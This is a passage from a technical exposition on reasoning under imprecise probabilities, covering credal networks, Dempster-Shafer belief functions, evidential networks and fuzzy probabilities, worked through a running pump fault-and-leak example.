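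The interval for a leak contains the estimates of 0.14, 0.19 and 0.22 from the raw proportions and the two common priors. The interval for a fault given a leak is very wide, although the same three calculations all gave about 0.65. They agreed because the two common priors raise both the estimated fault rate and the estimated leak rate of sound pumps, and these changes nearly cancel. The credal calculation allows a separate prior for each entry, including combinations whose effects all push the answer in the same direction. Whether this is too cautious depends on how plausible one finds such a combination of priors. The choice of s also matters considerably, since s = 1 narrows the intervals to 0.121 to 0.255 for a leak and 0.442 to 0.809 for a fault given a leak.

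The interval from 0.105 to 0.345 also gives no information about which values in it are more probable. Its ends are the worst cases, in which all three entries are at their limits at once.

The calculation lets the two leak rates vary independently, which is sometimes wrong. If the only doubt is about the shaking of the test rig, for example, both rates are too high or neither is. A builder can then list whole tables instead of separate intervals, such as one with leak rates of 0.6 and 0.05 and another with 0.8 and 0.15. Mauá and Cozman call this an extensive specification. The interval for a leak stays the same, but the interval for a fault given a leak shrinks to 0.372 to 0.837, because a high a no longer goes with a low b.

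Marchetti and Antonucci work through a medical case with the same shape. Doctors examined 40 patients with acute knee pain, using a quick manual test and then arthroscopy, which settles the diagnosis. The manual test was positive in 17 of the 23 patients with a sprained ligament and in 3 of the 17 without. If 20 per cent of a clinic's patients have the sprain, raw proportions put its probability after a positive test at 0.51. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 gives 0.44 to 0.53. (They print 1/3 as the lower bound, but their own intervals for the test give 0.44.)

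An interval probability may not settle a practical question. For example, Antonucci's network for debris flows (sudden slides of mud and rock) maps a Swiss basin, marking points grey where it predicts the lowest risk class and black where it cannot exclude a higher one.

### The strong extension and epistemic irrelevance

The pump calculation took one value from each interval and multiplied as in a Bayesian network. The general version of this is the strong extension. If K(Xᵢ | causes) is the credal set of a variable for one combination of states of its direct causes, the strong extension is

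convex hull of { P : P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ) }

where each factor may be any member of the matching local set. Taking the convex hull adds all mixtures of these products. Mauá and Cozman prove that every product of local corners is a corner of the strong extension, and that the lower and upper probabilities, including conditional ones, occur at such corners. The pump has three intervals with two ends each, so its strong extension has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners.

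The mixtures need not satisfy the independences in the graph. Suppose one pair of independent coins each land heads with probability 0.5, and another pair each do with probability 0.6. In an equal mixture of the two cases, a single coin lands heads with probability 0.55 and both do with probability 0.305, slightly more than 0.55 × 0.55. This does not affect the bounds, because they occur at the corners, where independence holds.

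The usual justification for the strong extension is that one correct Bayesian network exists and the analyst does not know its entries. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) calls this the "sensitivity analysis" interpretation. This interpretation suits a pump fleet, which has a definite fault rate. It is less convincing for an expert's odds on an invasion, because there may be no exact probability for the interval to contain.

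A variable Y is epistemically irrelevant to X if learning Y leaves the bounds on X unchanged. This definition does not assume that one network is correct. Mauá and colleagues adapt an example from Walley to show how epistemic irrelevance differs from the strong extension. Two coins each land heads with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and the example concerns the probability that they match. Under the strong extension, the coins are independent in every candidate network, so this probability ranges from 0.5, when at least one coin is fair, to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

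Under epistemic irrelevance the range is 5/11 to 5/9, or about 0.455 to 0.556. The lower end comes from a distribution that gives 2/11 to two tails and 3/11 to each of the other three results. Under this distribution, the first coin lands heads with probability 0.6 if the second shows tails and 0.5 if the second shows heads. The coins are dependent, but the first coin's probability of heads stays between 0.5 and 0.6 whatever the second shows, which is all the definition requires.

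The epistemic set always contains the strong one, so its answers are at least as wide. Epistemic irrelevance is also asymmetric, meaning Y can be irrelevant to X while X is relevant to Y, so the direction of an arrow matters in ways it does not in a Bayesian network. The two versions agree for the pump, because its network has only one arrow and so no independence assumption to interpret. Mauá and colleagues prove that they also agree for any tree-shaped network before any evidence is entered. Most published algorithms and applications use the strong extension.

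### Computing the bounds

Because the bounds occur at corners, a program could run an ordinary Bayesian calculation on every corner and keep the lowest and highest answers. The pump example needs eight runs, but *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) gives a three-variable network with up to 4¹⁸ corners, about 69 billion. Another method is to add a variable for each choice of corner and run ordinary Bayesian software on the enlarged network. JavaBayes does this, according to *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013). This saves programming effort but doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

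Even a single variable's credal set can have many corners. Mauá and colleagues construct a case in which ten simple upper limits on an eleven-state variable produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. A method that uses the limits directly can therefore need much less computation than one that must first list the corners.

The 2U algorithm, which Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published in 1998, is fast and exact, but it requires every variable to have two states and the graph to be a polytree. In a polytree, at most one path joins any two variables if one ignores the direction of the arrows. The algorithm passes messages between neighbouring nodes, as Pearl's method for Bayesian networks does, except that each message is a pair of bounds. When the pump leaks, the leak node sends the fault node the ratio r = a / b, which lies between 0.6 / 0.15 = 4 and 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. The fault node combines it with its own interval:

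P(F | L) = 1 / (1 + (1/θ − 1) / r)

With θ = 0.1 and r = 4 this is 0.308, and with θ = 0.3 and r = 16 it is 0.873, the same answers as before. Two numbers per message are enough because a two-state credal set is an interval. The amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the network.

For graphs that are not polytrees, loopy 2U repeats the message-passing until the bounds settle. Antonucci reports low errors after a few rounds, but the bounds are not guaranteed to settle. Antonucci's extension, GL2U, replaces each many-state variable with a cluster of two-state ones. In tests, it handled networks on which a local-search method ran out of memory, at around 80 nodes.

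Other methods treat the table entries as unknowns in an optimisation problem. The probability of a leak is a straight-line function of any one entry when the others stay fixed, so a search can adjust one entry at a time. With every entry at the middle of its interval, the pump has a leak probability of 0.22. Choosing the θ that minimises this probability lowers it to 0.16, then adjusting a lowers it to 0.15 and adjusting b lowers it to 0.105, the true minimum. Each step is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. In larger networks the search can stop above the true minimum because no single change lowers the probability further, and the reported interval is then too narrow. Marchetti and Antonucci note that the answer is exact if only one of the local sets is imprecise.

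Mauá and Cozman describe an exact version of variable elimination, a standard Bayesian technique, that keeps a list of candidates and prunes it along the way. To find the highest probability of a fault given a leak, the program records two numbers for each candidate, the probability of a leak without a fault and the probability of a leak with one. It discards a candidate if another has a first number no larger and a second number no smaller. In the pump network, the candidate with θ = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.05 has the pair (0.035, 0.24), so the other seven are discarded. The list can grow exponentially in the worst case, but in tests it usually stayed small enough for ordinary computers. If the credal sets are given as limits rather than corners, a builder can use a general solver for multilinear programmes, though these are slow and can be numerically unstable.

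The direction of an approximation's error matters in a safety assessment. The stepwise search can miss the worst case, while the careless interval arithmetic described above, which Tessem's early propagation method used, gives a range that always includes the worst case but may be too wide to be useful.

### How hard the problem is

No algorithm is likely to be fast on every credal network. Calculation in Bayesian networks is already hard for large, densely connected graphs. It is fast for trees and polytrees, but credal networks mostly lose that advantage.

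| Graph | Bayesian network | Strong extension | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Quick | NP-hard, even if only one variable has three states | Quick |
| Polytree with up to three states per variable | Quick | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph | Hard (PP-complete) | Harder (NP^PP-complete) | At least as hard (NP^PP-hard) |

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known. An NP^PP problem involves a search among candidates in which checking each one requires a full Bayesian calculation. These labels describe the worst case. Without evidence, bounds in a tree are quick to compute under either interpretation of independence. Some queries on hidden Markov models, which track a changing state from noisy measurements, are also quick to compute.

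Approximate inference is also hard. Mauá and colleagues cite a result by de Campos and Cozman that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a maximum error, even on polytrees. A method with such a guarantee exists if the number of states per variable is limited and the graph is not too far from a tree, but in practice it takes about as long as the exact version.

### Recent methods and software

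In 2025, Sangalli and colleagues tried to compute bounds faster by converting the intervals into belief functions, which put weight on sets of states. They considered only chains, where the exact bounds are easy to compute and can be used to check the results. The intervals do not determine the weights uniquely, and some choices give wrong answers. In their example, four states each have a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and the lower probabilities of the effect given each state are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The exact lower bound for the effect is 0.52, but one choice of weights that matches the intervals gives 0.54, which would exclude possible networks. They identify a standard choice of weights that never excludes possible networks, but its intervals are often too wide to be practical. They conclude that the method works well only in particular settings.

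Much older programs are still relevant for building credal networks. They include JavaBayes, the free program 2UBayes for networks of two-state variables, and an implementation of GL2U for general networks. Mauá and Cozman complain that such packages accept little more than lists of inequalities or corners, whereas Bayesian modellers have had full specification languages for years.

Newer code that uses credal sets often has a related purpose, putting bounds on the predictions of neural networks. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) builds a credal set from a lower and an upper probability for each class that a classifier can predict. *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does something similar for classifiers that work on linked data. Its graph records which data points are connected, not which variables cause which, so the method can measure how uncertain a prediction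 is but does not compute bounds through a causal network.

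## Belief functions and evidential networks

Dempster-Shafer theory, or evidence theory, uses belief functions, which assign weight to sets of states. Like credal networks, belief functions give a lower and an upper figure for every event. For the pump, the two approaches nearly agree on the chance of a leak but disagree widely on the chance that a leaking pump has the fault, because of an old dispute about what the weights mean.

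### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m gives each set of states a number between 0 and 1. The numbers add up to 1, and the empty set gets 0. The belief in an event A is the total mass that implies A, and its plausibility is the total mass that does not rule A out:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

It follows that Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). If m assigns all its mass to single states, belief and plausibility are equal and m is an ordinary probability distribution. If m assigns all its mass to the full set of states, it is vacuous.

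The pump's masses follow directly from the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2. The weight of its two imaginary observations goes to "either".

| Question | Yes | No | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pump have the fault? | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Does it leak, given the fault? | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Does it leak, given no fault? | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.1 |

The belief in a fault is 0.1 and its plausibility is 0.3, which gives the same interval as before. Any interval for a yes-or-no variable can be converted to masses in this way.

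With more states, some credal sets have no matching belief function. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives the case of two events that each have probability 1/2, with nothing known about how they are related. Suppose half the pumps have the fault and half have an old seal. Any one of the four combinations might never occur, so no single combination can carry mass. A belief of 1/2 in "fault" then requires a mass of 1/2 on the pair of combinations that include the fault. "No fault", "old seal" and "new seal" each require the same for their own pairs, so the masses would total 2, but they must sum to 1.

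### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two independent mass functions by intersecting their sets and multiplying their masses:

m(A) = K × sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A

K = 1 / (1 − κ), where κ is the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C that do not overlap

The quantity κ is the conflict, and K rescales what remains after removing it.

Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, illustrates the rule with a murder and three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness reports seeing a man, but the witness is drunk 20 per cent of the time, and the testimony is then uninformative. A mass of 0.8 therefore goes to {Peter, John} and 0.2 to the set of all three suspects. Investigators also found a blond hair, and John and Mary are both blond. The hair is relevant only if the room had been cleaned before the murder, which has a probability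 of 0.6.

| | Room cleaned (0.6) | Room not cleaned (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Witness sober (0.8) | John: 0.48 | Peter or John: 0.32 |
| Witness drunk (0.2) | John or Mary: 0.12 | Anyone: 0.08 |

Every pair of sets overlaps, so there is no conflict and K = 1. John's guilt has belief 0.48 and plausibility 1, and Peter's has belief 0 and plausibility 0.4.

The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If an analyst entered the same witness statement twice, the mass on {Peter, John} would rise from 0.8 to 0.96 without any new evidence. If Mary were the only blond suspect, a sober witness and a cleaned room would contradict each other, and the rule would discard that 0.48 and rescale the rest. (Zadeh's best-known objection to the rule concerns cases in which almost all the mass is in conflict.)

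### Turning a probability table into masses

Dempster's rule combines masses on the same set of states, but a row of a conditional table is about leaks only on the assumption that the pump has the fault, or that it does not. Philippe Smets solved this with conditional embedding, which turns each row into masses on pairs of states. The 0.6 for "leaks, given the fault" goes to the set

{(fault, leak), (no fault, leak), (no fault, dry)}

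This set excludes only a faulty pump that stays dry, so a sound pump may either leak or stay dry. The 0.2 for "dry, given the fault" goes to the set with "fault, dry" in place of "fault, leak", and the 0.2 for "either" goes to the set of all four pairs. The row for sound pumps works the same way.

Conditioning an embedded row on the pump having the fault gives back the original row. The embedded row contains no information about whether the pump has the fault. Denœux shows that it is the least committed mass function that gives back the original row.

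Dempster's rule then combines the two embedded rows, again without conflict. The nine products describe what a pump would do with the fault and without it.

| | Leaks without the fault (0.05) | Dry without it (0.85) | Either (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks with the fault (0.6) | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Dry with the fault (0.2) | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Either (0.2) | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The largest mass, 0.51, is on "leaks if it has the fault and only then".

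### From fault to leak

Combining this table with the masses for the fault itself gives a belief function on all four pairs. The belief in a leak collects the cases in which a leak is certain. If the pump has the fault, that takes a leak with the fault; if it has none, a leak without it. If the fault is undecided, the pump must leak either way, which has mass 0.03:

Bel(L) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.101

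Bel(dry) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.649

Pl(L) = 1 − 0.649 = 0.351

Sangalli and colleagues prove the general formula for a cause with any number of states. In this formula, every set of causes contributes its mass times the product of the beliefs for its members.

The credal network gave 0.105 to 0.345. The small difference arises because the two calculations treat the undecided 0.2 differently. Every pump leaks with a probability of at least 0.05, so the credal calculation multiplies the 0.2 by 0.05. The belief calculation multiplies it by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If nothing at all were known about the fault, the belief in a leak would be 0.03, which is lower than the belief for either faulty pumps (0.6) or sound ones (0.05).

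Pearl considers this a serious defect. If B follows from A with certainty 0.9 and from "not A" with certainty 0.7, then intuitively the belief in B should be at least 0.7, but the calculation gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The belief also falls as the categories get finer. In Pearl's example, Joe is either Jewish or Muslim, and the rules that Jews and Muslims avoid pork have strengths 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, so the belief that Joe avoids pork is 0.63. Replacing the first rule with separate rules for four Jewish groups, with strengths of 0.999, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, reduces this belief to 0.0575.

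### From leak to fault

Smets's generalised Bayesian theorem reverses the table. Once a leak has appeared, each row of the table can only count against its own cause:

1. A leak has plausibility 0.8 given the fault. The remaining 0.2 becomes mass on "no fault", and the 0.8 goes to "either".
2. A leak has plausibility 0.15 given no fault. The remaining 0.85 becomes mass on "fault", and the 0.15 goes to "either".
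3. Dempster's rule combines these two mass functions with the original masses for the fault.

Denœux compares the first two steps to a significance test, in which a surprising result counts against a hypothesis but an unsurprising one does not count in its favour.

Steps 1 and 2 together put 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 on "fault", 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 on "no fault" and 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 on "either". The other 0.17 is conflict. Step 3 then gives, before rescaling,

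fault: 0.1 × (0.68 + 0.12) + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.216

no fault: 0.7 × (0.03 + 0.12) + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.111

either: 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024

These add up to 0.351, the plausibility of a leak. Dividing by this total gives the fault a belief of 0.216 / 0.351 = 0.615 and a plausibility of 0.240 / 0.351 = 0.684.

The credal network gave 0.308 to 0.873 from the same inputs, an interval about eight times as wide. Most of the gap comes from the term 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.136, which covers the cases where the fault is undecided and the table rules out a leak from a sound pump, so a leak proves the fault. The credal calculation allows a true fault rate as low as 0.1, in which case none of the undecided 0.2 belongs to faulty pumps, even after a leak is observed.

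The belief answer can look precise when little is known. With an exact fault rate of 0.2 and the same uncertain leak rates, the belief answer for whether a leaking pump has the fault narrows to a single number, 0.571, while the credal interval is 0.5 to 0.8. With no information about the fault rate, the credal interval is 0 to 1, but the belief that a leaking pump has the fault is 0.68 / 0.83 = 0.82. In a fleet where 1 pump in 100 has the fault, the probability calculated from the raw proportions is 0.12.

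### Bounds on a probability, or weights of evidence

These two answers belong to different readings of the masses. On one reading, the pump type has a definite but unknown fault rate, and belief and plausibility are bounds on it. Dempster introduced the functions in this way. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, a paper first presented in 1990, take this reading as their starting point. Belief is the lowest probability among all the distributions that fit the masses, so the natural way to learn B is to apply Bayes' theorem to each distribution and take the extremes again. They prove that this amounts to

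Bel(A | B) = Bel(A and B) / (Bel(A and B) + Pl(not A and B))

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A and B) / (Pl(A and B) + Bel(not A and B))

For the pump, this gives 0.308 to 0.873, exactly the credal answer.

They use the three prisoners puzzle to show what goes wrong with Dempster's rule on this reading. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will be executed, and the third, chosen at random, will go free. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully says b. Before the answer, a's chance of going free was 1/3. It is still 1/3 if the jailer picks at random whenever both b and c are to die. If the jailer's habits are unknown, it can be anything from 0 to 1/2, which is what Fagin and Halpern's formula gives. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, whether the jailer names b or c.

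Fagin and Halpern explain that 1/2 is the right answer if the jailer says b whenever possible. Dempster's rule treats every undecided case as if it matched the observation. In the pump example, it therefore sets the probability of a leak to its maximum, 0.351, although the evidence allows much lower values.

Shafer's 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* developed the other reading, in which a mass measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. Denœux explains this with coded messages. Someone encodes a true statement with a code chosen at random, and we know the chance of each code but not which one was used. The mass on a set is then the chance that the decoded message means exactly "the answer is in this set". The drunken witness works in the same way, because the chances apply to what the testimony means, not to who the murderer is. On this view, the credal set associated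 with a belief function has no particular meaning.

Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, also from 1990, goes further and removes probability from the foundations. In the transferable belief model, masses are amounts of belief. If new information rules out some states, the mass on a set moves to the subset that remains. In Smets's example, an officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard an army camp with three posts. The first soldier always goes to post 1 or 2, the second might go to any post, and the third always goes to post 1. An attacker sees that post 2 is empty. The first soldier's 1/3 then moves to post 1, where it joins the third soldier's 1/3, so the belief that the guard is at post 1 becomes 2/3.

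Fagin and Halpern's formula gives a lower bound of only 1/2. If the first soldier usually goes to post 2, an empty post 2 suggests that the officer did not pick that soldier. The philosopher Isaac Levi made this objection to Dempster's rule in general, arguing that anyone who keeps the chances of selection at 1/3 must justify doing so. Smets replies that the attacker has no probabilities for which post each soldier prefers, and so has nothing from which to calculate a revision. He adds that anyone who assumes that such probabilities exist is already claiming some information. He accepts that anyone who makes that assumption should use bounds, and complains that too many authors apply Dempster's rule to masses that they interpret as bounds.

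In *Two Views of Belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1990) reach a similar conclusion from the opposing position. They argue that the known paradoxes arise from mixing two readings of a belief function, as bounds on a probability and as a representation of evidence. In their view, it makes sense to update belief functions that represent bounds, and to combine belief functions only if they represent evidence.

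| Reading | What 0.2 on "either" means | Rule for learning of a leak | Fault given a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The fault rate may be up to 0.2 above its minimum | Fagin and Halpern's formula | 0.308 to 0.873 |
| Evidence | With weight 0.2, the evidence does not settle whether this pump has the fault | Dempster's rule | 0.615 to 0.684 |

Pearl objects to the evidence reading even when people apply it consistently. In logical terms, belief in A is the probability that the evidence is enough to prove A, and Pearl asks why anyone would want that number. An engineer with a broken circuit wants to know the probability that a component is faulty, not the probability that the evidence proves it faulty. Pearl does find some uses for the probability of a proof. For example, a project manager might ask how likely a resource shortage is to force a design change. But there the conflicts between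 estimates are real shortages, and Dempster's rule would wrongly discard them.

Pearl illustrates the oddity with a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin. Paul's belief in winning is 0, since neither result of the toss guarantees a win. Learning that the sandwich was ham would raise it to 1/2, and so would learning that it was turkey. Someone who acted on these beliefs would pay to find out what was in the sandwich, although the answer could not change Paul's chances.

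Fagin and Halpern's formula avoids this problem, but learning B and then C can give a different result from learning C and then B, because a belief function does not record everything about the set of distributions behind it. For example, if a and b are always equally probable, each with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, the belief function records the two ranges but not the equality. Pearl adds that the formula does not cover uncertain evidence, such as a report that may be mistaken. Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order and handles such reports easily.

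The bounds reading fits the pump better because the masses come from counts of other pumps, which estimate a rate. Those counts are not reports about the pump on the bench, so 0.51 is hardly the chance that someone has told us "this one leaks only if it has the fault". The interval from 0.308 to 0.873 is therefore the safer one to report. The evidence reading would suit an input such as one fitter's unreliable recollection of having replaced this pump's bearing.

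### Valuation networks

Several designs extend these calculations to larger networks. Prakash Shenoy's valuation networks, which date from the late 1980s, are the most general. They have one kind of node for variables and another for mass functions, which Shenoy calls valuations, and they link each valuation to the variables it concerns. Inference combines the valuations with Dempster's rule and removes the variables not of interest.

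Computing the combined mass function in one step soon becomes impossible, because it can put mass on a huge number of sets. A single yes-or-no variable has three possible sets, and the pump's two variables have 15. If every table row has some mass on "either", the combined function puts mass on 99 sets for a chain of three yes-or-no variables, 5,211 for five and about 113 million for ten.

Shenoy's solution, known as local computation, removes each variable as soon as no remaining valuation mentions it. In a chain of yes-or-no variables, the program never handles more than two neighbouring variables, or 15 sets, at a time. But a variable and its direct causes must be handled together. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes gives 16 combinations of states and up to 65,535 sets, and a fourth cause raises the maximum to more than 4 billion sets.

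Denœux describes ways to reduce the computation. A program can keep the sets with the largest masses and merge the others into one, which loses precision but adds no unsupported claims. If the user wants only the most plausible state of a variable, the program can multiply the plausibilities of the single states and ignore the larger sets.

A valuation network has no built-in direction from cause to effect. If a builder enters one rule that a fault causes a leak and another that a new seal prevents leaks, each with strength 0.6, then learning that the seal is new produces a belief of 0.6 that the pump is dry, and hence a belief of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 that it has no fault. But the age of a seal is no evidence about a fault elsewhere in the pump. Pearl raised this objection with a different example, and says that it applies to conditional embedding as well as to simpler ways of encoding rules.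 The remedy is to embed a full table for the leak, with a row for every combination of fault and seal. Such a table carries no evidence about the causes on its own, but it grows as quickly with the number of causes as a Bayesian table does.

### Directed evidential networks

Boutheina Ben Yaghlane and Khaled Mellouli (2008) keep the arrows in their directed evidential networks. Each variable has a conditional belief function for each state of its causes, much like the rows of a Bayesian table. The program does not need to store masses on pairs of states. It calculates the row for "either" from the other rows, as in the products 0.03 and 0.17 above, and reasons backward with the generalised Bayesian theorem. For the pump, this gives the same answers as embedding, 0.101 to 0.351 and 0.615 to 0.684.

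The method passes messages between neighbouring nodes, which is straightforward in a polytree. For other graphs, the program must first group variables into clusters and arrange the clusters in a tree, and the number of sets again grows quickly within each cluster. The method also requires independent evidence for each row, because it multiplies figures from different rows. The pump's two leak rates may share an error from the test rig, which the masses cannot represent.

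### Adding an "either" state to a Bayesian network

Christophe Simon and Philippe Weber, who work on the reliability of engineering systems, found a way to run evidential networks on ordinary Bayesian software. They give each yes-or-no variable a third state, "either", and enter masses in place of probabilities. The pump's leak table then has three rows, for "fault", "no fault" and "either". If the "either" row has 0.03 for "leak", 0.17 for "dry" and 0.8 for "either", the software computes masses of 0.101 for "leak" and 0.25 for "either". Their sum, 0.351, is the plausibility of a leak.

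Backward reasoning fails because the software treats the three states as mutually exclusive. Entering "leak" as an observation gives 0.594 to 0.653 for the fault, because the software discards the cases in which the table left the leak undecided. Entering "leak or either" keeps those cases but gives 0.228 to 0.701, because the software no longer distinguishes the undecided cases that would prove the fault. Neither result agrees with Dempster's rule or with Fagin and Halpern's formula.

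Misuri, Khakzad and colleagues (2018) met this limit in *Tackling uncertainty in security assessment of critical infrastructures*, where they modelled attacks on protected sites with both evidential and credal networks. The two gave much the same forward predictions. The researchers concluded that the evidential network could not be updated for backward reasoning, and proposed switching to an equivalent credal network. An analyst who does this with the pump is treating belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability, and reports 0.308 to 0.873 for the fault.

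The third state also makes the tables larger. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows instead of 1,024. A variable with more than two states needs an extra state for every group of two or more, so five states become 31.

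## Fuzzy probabilities, possibility and fuzzy cognitive maps

Probabilities, credal sets and belief functions deal with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether the pump has the fault. Many statements in a risk assessment are vague, so they are not simply true or false. If a gauge reads 8 bar, an engineer may call "the pressure is high" true to degree 0.7. A better gauge would not change the 0.7, because the reading is not in doubt and the word "high" has no sharp boundary. *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States* (Dubois, 2011) defines uncertainty, by contrast, as not knowing whether a proposition is true.

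Vagueness and uncertainty need different arithmetic. In Zadeh's fuzzy logic, the truth of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees, the truth of "A or B" is the larger, and the truth of "not A" is 1 minus the truth of A. Halliwell, Keppens and Shen, in *Linguistic Bayesian Networks for Reasoning with Subjective Probabilities in Forensic Statistics*, give the example of a claret that is red to degree 0.7 and a postbox that is red to degree 1, so "both are red" is true to degree 0.7. Probabilities don't combine like this. A coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and tails with probability 0.5, but the probability that it does both is 0, whereas the fuzzy rule would give 0.5. The fuzzy rules also make "the claret is red or it is not" true only to degree 0.7, which is tolerable for a colour, but "the pump has the fault or it does not" has to be certain. Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility theory,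 probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, blame the controversies over fuzzy methods on a confusion between degrees of belief and degrees of truth.

The term "fuzzy probability" is also ambiguous. *Towards a linguistic probability theory* (Halliwell and Shen, 2002) distinguishes the probability of a vague event from a vague probability. Suppose tomorrow's pressure will be 6, 8 or 10 bar with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these pressures count as high to degrees 0.2, 0.7 and 1. Zadeh's probability that the pressure will be high is the probability-weighted average of these degrees, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.51, which is an exact number for a vague event. The statement "the chance of a leak is about 0.7" instead gives a vague probability for a sharply defined event.

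People use the name "fuzzy causal network" for three methods that have little in common: Bayesian networks with vague probabilities in their tables; possibilistic networks, which replace probabilities with degrees of possibility; and fuzzy cognitive maps, which simulate influences without probabilities.

### Bayesian networks with fuzzy probabilities

A fuzzy number gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The triangular number (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) has membership 0 at 0.1, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.2 and falls back to 0 at 0.3. In the pump example, the three fuzzy numbers peak at the Bayesian estimates of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and each spans its credal interval for s = 2.

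Zadeh's extension principle carries fuzzy numbers through a formula. Each combination of input values takes the lowest degree among them, and each output value takes the highest degree among the combinations that produce it. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail. The car fails with probability 0.46. The phone fails with probability 0.8 to degree 1, or 0.5 to degree 0.7. The trip therefore fails with probability 0.368 to degree 1, or 0.23 to degree 0.7.

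With continuous fuzzy numbers it is easier to work with cuts. The cut at height α is the set of values whose membership is at least α, and for a triangular number it is an interval. At each height the leak calculation is the credal one, with the lowest values of all three entries at one end and the highest at the other:

lower end: 0.105 + 0.11α + 0.005α²

upper end: 0.345 − 0.13α + 0.005α²

| Height | P(F) | P(L given F) | P(L given no F) | Leak | Fault given a leak |
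|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.105 to 0.345 | 0.308 to 0.873 |
| Half | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.075 to 0.125 | 0.161 to 0.281 | 0.479 to 0.769 |
| Peak | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.636 |

The base of the fuzzy answer is the credal interval, and its peak is the Bayesian answer. The squared terms make the sides curve slightly, so the result is no longer a triangle. Many programs approximate it with a triangle to reduce computation. Dang and colleagues object that these approximations generally overestimate the probability of failure, with no guaranteed limit on the error.

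The exact calculation takes little computing in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back through AND and OR gates to the failures of components. Making a component more likely to fail can never make the system less likely to fail, so at each cut the components' lower ends give the lower end of the answer and their upper ends give the upper end. Ten cuts take twenty ordinary calculations. On 125 published test trees, with 239 nodes on average, Dang and colleagues needed less than three seconds per tree. In causal networks, raising an input probability doesn't always move the answer in the same direction. As in the credal calculation, each bound on the probability of a fault given a leak combines the lower ends of some inputs with the upper ends of others. In a large network, a program has to search for the combination that gives each bound at every cut, which makes the problem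 at least as hard as in a credal network.

A program that treats the fuzzy shares of faulty and sound pumps as unrelated makes the same error as the careless interval calculation. The half-height cut of the leak probability widens to [0.154, 0.294], but the peak stays at 0.22, so checking only the peak won't reveal the error.

Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized*, show that treating repeated appearances of a variable separately can add impossible values to the result. In their counterexample, an event has a probability v of either 0 or 1, each with full membership, and the system fails with probability 0.5v + 0.5(0.5 + 0.5v). The only correct answers are 0.25 and 1. A program that handles the two appearances of v separately also reports 0.5 and 0.75, because it lets v be 0 in one place and 1 in the other.

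Jain and Agogino point out in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis Using Fuzzy Influence Diagrams* (2013) that fuzzy probabilities are not ordinary fuzzy numbers, because the axioms of probability constrain them. Halliwell and colleagues take a slightly biased coin and assign "even chance" to both heads and tails. The fuzzy sum extends above 1, so it isn't a probability of any kind. They therefore weaken the addition rule, so that the sum for two exclusive events must contain the probability that one or the other happens but need not equal it. They propose networks based on this rule for court evidence, with entries like "quite likely" and "nearly impossible". One example is the number of glass fragments a laboratory would find on the clothes of a man who had smashed a shop window.

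The fuzzy answer is not a probability distribution, so its half-height cut, from 0.161 to 0.281, does not have a 50 per cent chance of containing the leak rate. The upper end is reached only if all three entries are halfway between their peaks and their upper limits. If the triangles were independent probability distributions, the chance of all three entries being at least that high would be 1 in 512. The extension principle still gives the combination a degree of 0.5, because it takes the minimum of the three degrees and does not lower it when several high values must occur together. This caution is reasonable if the three entries might share an error, for example from a bad test rig, and excessive if they don't.

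### Converting back to one number

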